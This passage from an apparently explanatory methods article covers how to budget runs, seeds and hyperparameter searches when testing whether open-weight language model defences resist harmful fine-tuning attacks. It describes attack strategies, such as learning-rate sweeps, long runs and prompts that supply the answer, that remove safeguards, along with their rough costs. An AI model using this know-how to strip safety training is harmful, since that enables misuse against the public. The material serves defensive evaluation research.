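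O'Brien and colleagues ran two full fine-tuning attacks and two LoRA attacks, all at a learning rate of 2e-5. That is close to the usual best rate for full fine-tuning, but about a fiftieth of the best LoRA rate in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments. Over 10,000 steps, the learning rates add up to at most 0.2, the same as in 200 steps at a constant 1e-3. The longer run sees 50 times as much text at the same batch size, which probably matters a lot when the attacker has to teach the model new facts. Even so, the LoRA attacks may have been weaker than we would expect from their length.

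The plots show the average of all four runs, so a weaker result from LoRA could partly hide a stronger one from full fine-tuning. The evidence strongly supports the claim that the filtered models resist long attacks at a learning rate of 2e-5, but it doesn't show that they resist every attack of up to 10,000 steps. To extend the claim, a team could first run 1,000-step attacks at three other learning rates, which would take less than a third of the training compute of one full-length attack. It would then need a long run only at rates where knowledge returned faster than at 2e-5.

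O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could answer questions about the missing knowledge when the prompt included a passage with the answer, a limit that longer fine-tuning alone would not have revealed. Adding Circuit Breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, reduced this ability, but none of their models resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with such passages. Their claim of tamper resistance is therefore about knowledge stored in the weights.

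A score at the end of a run can also miss how quickly a safeguard failed. *TamperTest*, a testing framework presented in 2026, measures a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning and summarizes it in one number, the tamper resistance integral. This kind of measure could distinguish a defence that delays harm from one that does nothing, even if both models end up equally harmful. A single number can still hide the worst checkpoint, which is the one an attacker would keep, so a team should also publish the whole curve.

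### Is a worst-case search unfair to defences?

Defence developers could object that these searches are unfair to them. In the main TamperBench experiments, the attacker gets 40 attempts per attack after the defender has finished, while most of the re-implemented defences use default settings. Some developers had weaker attackers in mind, and one success in 40 attempts can make a defence look like a complete failure. If enough searching can break any defence, a test that counts only the worst result will rate them all the same, even those that make attacks much harder.

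It is at least realistic to assume that the attacker moves after the developer. Once a developer releases a model's weights, an attacker can try as many settings as their budget allows, and the developer can't change copies people have already downloaded.

Qi and colleagues answer the complaint about weaker attackers by comparing defences to safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover every possible attack, but the testers try hard within its limits. Defence developers can similarly limit their claim to a certain kind of attacker, as long as they search thoroughly within that limit. When Qi and colleagues reran the attacks on RepNoise and TAR, they stayed mostly within the conditions the developers had claimed to defend against, and both defences still failed.

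Hossain and colleagues dealt with the complaint about default settings by tuning two defences as well. One was Booster, which trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning makes less progress. The other, TAR-V, is a simplified version of TAR. They tested both on three models in three stages:

1. They weakened the LoRA attack by allowing at most 64 steps and making only 2% of the training data harmful. They ran a 40-trial search on the undefended model and kept the most harmful setting.
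2. They searched for the defence settings that left the model least harmful after this one attack, using 30 trials.
3. They attacked the resulting model with new searches of both the weakened attack and the full-strength one.

The third stage matters because the second could produce a defence that works only against one learning rate and one training length. It also keeps the reported score separate from the runs that selected the defence. If both searches in the third stage took 40 trials, testing one defence on one model would take 150 attacks and 30 rounds of defence training.

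Tuning helped against the weakened attack. It lowered Booster's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but less on the base version of Llama-3-8B, from 0.56 to 0.41. TAR-V's score fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tuned versions also lost less general ability than the default ones in five of six cases. But under the full-strength attack, every harm score was at least 0.82, with or without tuning.

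The result for Booster on Qwen3-8B could support a useful claim about an attacker with limited access, such as someone who can slip only a few harmful examples into a short training job run by a company. It provides almost no evidence about an attacker who has the weights. The test also doesn't fully settle whether the searches are fair to defences, because Hossain and colleagues tuned the defences only against the weakened attack. Tuning them against the full-strength attack might have improved protection by an unknown amount.

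The objection is most convincing when a study reports only the maximum, which doesn't show how hard it was to find. Suppose a team tries the same 40 random settings on two models, and the attack succeeds with 30 of them on the undefended model but only two on the defended one. The maximum harm score might be the same for both, but an attacker choosing settings at random would need an average of 1.3 attempts on the undefended model and 20 on the defended one. Reporting the number of successes shows this benefit of the defence, provided the trials are random or evenly spread.

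The difference may matter less in practice if each attempt is cheap. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000-step attacks in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. At that price, 20 attempts would cost $4,000, which many attackers could afford. According to the post, nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps an attacker needs changes with model size, so these figures may not carry over to much larger models. The estimate of 20 attempts is also very rough because it is based on two successes. The 95% confidence interval for the average number of attempts runs from about 6 to about 160, or about $1,200 to more than $30,000.

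## Dividing a fixed budget among conditions, settings and seeds

Suppose the team with 48 runs wants to test two defences instead of one. With the undefended model, that makes three conditions and leaves 16 runs for each. The team could repeat one attack with 16 seeds, try 16 different attacks once each, or do some of both.

The right split depends on two kinds of error. If an attack's learning rate suits one model better than another, the comparison is biased, and more seeds at that rate only measure the biased difference more precisely. If the team runs each attack only once, chance can decide which defence looks better. For a difference between conditions A and B with $n$ seeds each, the average squared error is

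$$(\text{tuning bias})^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{n}$$

More seeds shrink only the second term. The LoRA study from earlier shows how large the first can be. At a learning rate of 2e-4, Lee and colleagues measured an accuracy of 17.54% for LoRA and 20.68% for PiSSA, with standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.77 between runs. If a team trained each method with 16 seeds at that rate, PiSSA's lead of 3.14 points would have a standard error of

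$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29^2 + 0.77^2}{16}} \approx 0.21$$

The 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.7 to 3.6 points, so the result would look reliable. But PiSSA's lead is only 0.22 points when each method uses its own best learning rate. As an estimate of that lead, the first result is off by 2.92 points, or 14 times its standard error.

Other comparisons of LoRA variants have the same problem. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that several variants beat plain LoRA at low learning rates, but their advantage gradually disappears as the learning rate approaches LoRA's best. In *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026), PiSSA does better than another variant, MiLoRA, with large batches and worse with small ones. The papers that introduced these two variants used different training settings and reached contradictory conclusions on the same benchmarks.

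### Tuning adds randomness of its own

A sweep with one run per setting can pick a different "best" setting when repeated. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Xavier Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much this matters on five tasks: two image tasks, two language tasks for BERT (an early language model), and one predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule.

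For each source of randomness in training, such as the choice of training examples, their order and the starting weights, they did 200 runs that differed only in that source. They also repeated whole hyperparameter searches 20 times with each of three search methods, using up to 200 trials per search. The choice of data caused the most variance. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and the searches caused about as much as the starting weights, on average.

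Suppose a search takes $T$ runs and the team wants $k$ measurements of the tuned method. The ideal approach repeats the search for every measurement, which takes about $kT$ runs. If one measurement has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average is $\sigma^2/k$. A cheaper approach searches once and trains the chosen setting $k$ times, for $k + T$ runs. These measurements are correlated because they all depend on the same search. If $V$ is the variance of one such measurement and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two of them, the variance of their average is

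$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

As $k$ grows, the first term goes to zero but the second approaches $\rho V$. Averaging $k$ runs therefore gives the same variance as averaging only $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent runs. With $\rho$ = 0.2, five runs are equivalent to 2.8 independent runs and 100 are equivalent to 4.8. The average can also be biased, because the chosen setting may have suited the particular seeds and data used in the search.

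For 100 measurements, the ideal approach took 1,070 hours and the faster one took 21, a 51-fold reduction. How much precision the faster approach lost depended on what Bouthillier and colleagues varied between runs. When they varied only the starting weights, 100 runs gave no more precision than about two ideal measurements. When they varied everything except the tuned settings, 100 runs were as precise as between two and 100 ideal measurements, depending on the task.

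A fine-tuning team should vary several things at once across its confirmation runs, including the data order, LoRA's starting matrices and, if possible, the sample of training examples. This takes no extra compute, but it doesn't remove the effect of having tuned only once, so someone who repeats the whole sweep may get a result outside the reported error bars.

Bouthillier and colleagues also propose calling method A better than method B only if its win rate in paired runs is clearly above 50% and plausibly at least 75%. In simulations with 50 pairs, this rule led to a false winner about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of meaningful differences. Comparing single runs led to a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful differences. With only five pairs, A would need to win all five for chance to be an unlikely explanation, since it would do so about once in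 32 tries if the two methods were equally good.

### How many settings to try

The largest recent evidence on tuning budgets comes from offline policy learning rather than language models. In offline policy learning, a program learns from recorded examples how to control a robot or play a game. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained 162,864 controllers using ten algorithms and 114 datasets, with up to 200 trials per algorithm-dataset pair. They then checked how quickly smaller searches reached the same conclusions as the full ones.

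On Atari games, the ranking of the algorithms quickly approached its final order over the first 10 to 25 trials and then stayed fairly stable. On tasks with continuous movements, such as controlling a robot arm, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle. A search can therefore find good settings for each algorithm before it can reliably show which algorithm is better. Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a compromise.

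The team's 16 runs per condition fall short of that, but its search is smaller. Some of the algorithms in the robot study had six or more hyperparameters to tune, while the team may vary only the learning rate and training length, and it can start from published values.

In the robot study, scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% without outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, scores varied about as much between seeds as between settings. This suggests using the first runs to try different settings, then repeating the remaining candidates with new seeds once they all look good.

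With few runs, it also helps to tune fewer hyperparameters. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, compared optimizers on nine tasks, giving each the same number of random trials. For Adam, they tested tuning the learning rate alone and tuning it with three other hyperparameters. On the classification tasks, tuning only the learning rate gave better average results with budgets of up to 16 trials, but tuning all four sometimes did better with larger budgets.

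In the Gemma experiment, tuning the learning rate also helped much more than tuning the batch size. With PiSSA's learning rate fixed at 2e-5, the best of three batch sizes gave 16.1% accuracy. Tuning the learning rate instead gave about 20.6% at each of the three batch sizes.

Even if every condition gets the same number of trials, the team still has to choose the search range. Teja S and colleagues treat the range, and how likely the search is to try each value in it, as part of the optimizer they are testing. A safety team can likewise treat the range as part of the attack and publish the two together. If one defence has five settings of its own and another has one, the team should also say which settings it tuned, since 16 trials are probably too few to tune all five well.

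### Plotting the best result against the number of trials

The result of a comparison can depend on the tuning budget, even when both conditions get the same budget. A tuning curve shows this by plotting the expected best score after one trial, two trials and so on. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) explains how to estimate the whole curve from one random search.

If $P(V \le v)$ is the share of settings that score at most $v$, the best of $n$ independently drawn settings scores at most $v$ with probability $P(V \le v)^n$. The expected best score is therefore

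$$\sum_v v \times \left[P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\right]$$

The team takes the shares from its own results, so the curve needs no additional training. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each for a simple statistical classifier and a neural network. The classifier had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, but the network overtook it with more. Reporting only the best of all 50 trials would have hidden this change.

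*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that this estimate is too low on average because the formula allows the same run to be drawn more than once. With 16 runs and $n$ = 16, it leaves out the best run 36% of the time, although a search that used all 16 would always include it. Averaging over sets of $n$ different runs avoids this bias.

The Gemma results can illustrate such a curve. Suppose a team picks its learning rates at random from the 12 that Lee and colleagues tested, never choosing the same one twice:

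| Rates tried | LoRA, expected best (%) | PiSSA, expected best (%) | PiSSA's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 16.4 | 17.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 19.1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 19.8 | 20.3 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 20.5 | 20.7 | 0.2 |

PiSSA has an advantage for someone who can do only one or two runs. It reaches at least 15% accuracy at seven of the 12 learning rates, compared with five for LoRA. But this advantage depends on the range of rates tested. Without the six lowest rates, LoRA would score 0.65 points higher on average for a single rate chosen at random.

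For an attack, the curve would show the most harmful usable model an attacker can expect to get after a given number of attempts. Two defences with the same worst result could have very different curves.

These curves are unreliable when they come from few runs. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, compared two text classifiers using different samples of 25 trials each. Whether one classifier ever overtook the other depended on the sample, and the plotted curves did not show this.

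Their solution is to draw a confidence band around each curve. A simple version starts with the share of settings that score below each value. With probability $1-\alpha$, the observed shares from $N$ random trials are all within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

of the true shares. At 80% confidence, that is 0.27 for 16 trials and 0.15 for 48. Raising the limits to the power $n$ then gives limits for the best of $n$ trials. For example, if between 50% and 90% of settings score below 0.6, the chance that the best of five also scores below 0.6 is anywhere from 3% to 59%. Lourie and colleagues developed narrower bands, but 16 runs per condition will still give only a rough curve.

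In a case study with 48 trials for each of two BERT-like models, the bands around their tuning curves separated the newer model from the older one at every tuning budget. The study tentatively suggests calling the evidence strong when the bands don't overlap over a substantial part of the curve, fair when each band excludes the other curve's central estimate, and weak when only one does.

A team that wants a tuning curve should draw the settings for its main search independently and at random. It can't use runs from a grid or from refining around an earlier result, because the calculation requires independent random settings.

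### Three ways to use 16 runs

The team could use its 16 runs per condition for a staged search instead of putting them all into seeds or settings:

1. Train one run at each of seven learning rates, half a decade apart, from 3e-6 to 3e-3. Use 512 steps for all of them.
2. Find the most harmful run that keeps enough general ability, and try four more settings around it. These are the same rate at 1,024 steps, the next lower rate at 1,024 steps, the next higher rate at 256 steps, and a rate halfway to the better neighbour at 512 steps. If the best rate is at the end of the range, replace the halfway rate with one beyond that end.
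3. Choose the most harmful usable setting among the 11.
4. Train that setting with five new seeds and report only their average.

The three conditions follow the same rule but may end up with different settings. This is how the three plans would work for the lead of PiSSA over LoRA, where only the learning rate varies:

| Plan for each method | Settings | Runs behind the reported score | Tuning bias (points) | Standard error (points) |
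|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 seeds at 2e-4 | 1 | 16 | 2.92 | 0.21 |
| 16 settings, one seed each | 16 | 1 | Small | About 1.1 |
| Staged search | 11 | 5 | Small | 0.49 |

With one seed per setting, the reported lead is the difference between two single runs. If both searches found the true best rates, PiSSA would score higher only 58% of the time. Each method also has 16 chances to score high by luck, which inflates its best score more when many of its settings perform about equally well.

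One seed per setting works well, though, for estimating how much a defence lowers harm on average across a stated range, because all 16 pairs of runs contribute to the estimate and the team doesn't have to single out one setting. It also gives the most detailed curve of harm against learning rate.

The staged search would probably show a small lead for PiSSA, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so the team would correctly conclude that it had found no clear difference. The team could still choose the wrong rate because the search relies on single runs. For LoRA, one run at 1.1e-3 has a 30% chance of beating one at 6.3e-4, although the true average at 1.1e-3 is 0.63 points lower. That 0.63-point error is much smaller than the 2.92-point error from using one untuned rate for both methods.

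The disadvantage is lower precision. With 16 seeds per method at a well-chosen rate, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 points, but with five seeds the difference would have to be about 1.6 points for the same chance. If the team knows a good setting for every condition from earlier work on the same models, it can skip most of the search and use the runs for seeds.

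The staged plan also uses more compute than 16 equal runs of 512 steps. The equal runs take 8,192 steps in total, while the plan takes 8,960 if the chosen length is 512 steps and 11,520 if it is 1,024. With eight-minute evaluations and the training speed assumed earlier, the plan takes 5% to 21% longer overall. A team with a fixed number of GPU-hours should reserve enough for the longer version before starting.

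### When no setting should break the safeguard

To support the claim that no setting in a range breaks a safeguard, the team needs more settings and fewer repeats. It should also drop one of the two defences, because each defence needs its own search. The 48 runs could then be:

- 32 attacks on the defended model, drawn at random from the whole range
- eight more attacks near the most harmful results
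- four repeats of the most harmful setting with new seeds
- four attacks on the undefended model, to check that the recipe works at all.

The undefended model gets only four runs because the claim is about how much harm an attack can do to the defended model, not the precise difference between the two models. The team should do these four runs first, because if all four attacks fail on the undefended model, the other 44 runs provide little evidence about the defence.

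If none of $n$ random attacks succeeds, the team can be 95% confident that the share of successful attacks in the range is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 32 attacks, that is 8.9%. If the team had kept both defences and used 16 random attacks on each, it would have been 17%. The eight extra attacks don't count towards this figure because the team chose them after seeing results, but they may find a success that the random ones missed.

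The limit is on the fraction of runs that succeed, not the fraction of settings that can work. If attacks in a fifth of the range work with 30% of seeds, only 6% of random runs succeed, and 32 failures can't rule that out. The four repeats help a little, since an attack that works with 30% of seeds would fail in all four only 24% of the time.

A single confirmed success disproves the claim. The team should then stop searching for more harmful settings and use the remaining runs to measure how often the attack works and across what range of settings. These runs can support a narrower claim, such as resistance to learning rates below 1e-4, but the team should test the new limit with runs it didn't use to choose that limit.

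### With 12 runs, or 200

With 12 runs, three conditions would get only four runs each. That isn't enough to tune the attacks and repeat the results, so the team should test one defence against the undefended model. Even then, trying four learning rates and doing two confirmation runs per model could reliably detect only very large differences, about 0.22 on a 0-to-1 harm scale if the standard deviation is 0.039.

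The team would do better to claim an effect at one published setting. For each model, it can run four seeds at that setting, one run at a learning rate about 3.2 times lower, and one at a learning rate about 3.2 times higher. With four seeds per model, it can detect a difference of about 0.09.

The two extra learning rates can show that the main comparison is misleading. In the main comparison at 2e-4, PiSSA would lead LoRA by 3.14 points. Its average lead is 4.88 points at 6.3e-5, but it trails by an average of 1.35 points at 6.3e-4. With a single run of each method at 6.3e-4, LoRA would come out ahead about 88% of the time, so the team would usually see that it can't claim a general advantage for PiSSA.

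Published defaults are a reasonable starting point for such a small experiment, though they don't replace tuning. Omi and colleagues built default settings from the best 10% of trials on other tasks and tested them on 25 new ones. Without any trials on the new tasks, these settings raised the average score from 0.47 with a software library's defaults to 0.70, about half the gain from full tuning, which reached 0.93.

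Twelve runs are too few to support a claim about every setting in a wide range. If an attack fails at 12 randomly chosen settings, its success rate across the range could still be as high as 22%. The team could instead test a short list of allowed settings. If a fine-tuning service lets customers choose from three learning rates and two training lengths, 12 runs cover all six combinations once on each of the two models. A single run per combination could still miss attacks that work only with some seeds.

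With 200 runs and three conditions, the team has several good options:

| Plan | Runs | Suitable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Staged search on four models, 16 runs per condition | 192 | The defences' effects vary little, or a lot, between models |
| One model, with 46 settings and 20 confirmation runs per condition | 198 | A difference of about 0.035 on this model |
| One model, with two separate searches of 23 settings and ten confirmation runs after each | 198 | The difference survives retuning |

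For a claim about a defence in general, the four-model plan is usually better. In the robot study, random sets of ten datasets gave a different winning algorithm from the full set of 57 about 25% of the time, and sets of 20 did so about 15% of the time. Four models are still a small sample, but a more precise result on one model can't show whether a defence works on another.

The two-search plan is useful when critics will probably object mainly that the team tuned badly or got lucky. If the two searches produce different settings but a similar-sized difference between conditions, that objection becomes much weaker. If the sizes don't match, the team learns that the error bars from its seeds were too narrow.

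To support a claim about every setting, the team could run 150 random attacks on one defended model, 20 follow-ups, ten repeats and 20 attacks on the undefended model. If none of the 150 attacks succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 2%.

### A control shared by several treatments

When a team compares several defences with one undefended model, the control appears in every comparison. It can therefore be worth giving the control more seeds than each defence. Let the control have $n_0$ seeds and each of $k$ defences have $n$. If all runs have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of each comparison is

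$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_0} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

and the total number of runs is $n_0 + kn$. One more seed for every defence takes $k$ runs, while one more for the control takes a single run. Moving a small number of runs from the defences to the control reduces the first term in proportion to $1/n_0^2$ and increases the second in proportion to $1/(kn^2)$. The best split makes these equal, which gives

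$$n_0 = n\sqrt{k}$$

| Defences | Total seeds | Equal split | Standard error | Larger control | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 5 each | 0.63σ | 7, and 4 per defence | 0.63σ |
| 4 | 30 | 6 each | 0.58σ | 10, and 5 per defence | 0.55σ |
| 9 | 60 | 6 each | 0.58σ | 15, and 5 per defence | 0.52σ |

For the team's two defences, giving the control more runs makes almost no difference, so five confirmation runs for each condition are fine. With nine defences, it improves each comparison with the control by the same amount as increasing the total number of runs by 25%, but makes comparisons between two defences about 10% less precise. A team that mainly wants to rank the defences should therefore keep the equal split.

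The rule applies only to the confirmation runs. Giving the undefended model three times as many settings in the search would bring back the unequal tuning that the rest of the plan is meant to prevent. Because the defences share a control, an error in the control's average shifts every comparison in the same direction. If that average is 0.03 too high, every defence looks 0.03 better than it is.

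### What to record

A critic can check how a team divided its budget only if the team publishes the whole sweep. The record should contain:

- **Ranges.** The lower and upper limit of every setting that varied, whether its scale was linear or logarithmic, and the values of the settings that stayed fixed.
- **Rules.** How the team chose settings, extended the range, stopped runs early and picked the setting to confirm, with the date on which it wrote these rules down.
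- **Runs.** The condition, setting, seed, number of steps, training loss, harm score and general ability for every run, and whether the run belonged to the search or the confirmation.
- **Failures.** Every run that crashed, diverged or produced unusable text, and whether the team repeated it.
- **Compute.** Hours of training and evaluation for each condition, including pilots, along with the hardware and software versions.

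The team needs a separate rule for failed runs. If a run stops because a machine lost power, the team can repeat it with the same seed, since the failure gives no information about the attack. But a run that diverges because the learning rate is too high is a result, and should count as one of the condition's trials. If the team replaces diverged runs for the undefended model but not for the defended ones, the undefended model gets extra chances to produce a harmful result.

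Readers can also use the record to check whether the range was wide enough. For random searches, Omi and colleagues counted the trials with at least one setting within 5% of a limit. The share of such trials among the best 10% differed from the share among all trials by a median of only 0.1 percentage points across algorithms, so good settings weren't concentrated near the limits. A team with 32 random attacks has only three in its top 10%, so it should look at where the few most harmful ones fall in the range.

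The same seed can produce different trained models if the hardware or software version changes. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results from different GPU models and PyTorch versions, so they had to hold both constant before they could measure any other source of variation.

Few papers used to report all this. When Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, none included everything they recommended reporting. They also estimated that one published result had needed about 18 GPU-days of tuning, which its paper hadn't reported. Someone who tried to reproduce that result in an afternoon might have blamed the method for a worse score that came only from their smaller budget.
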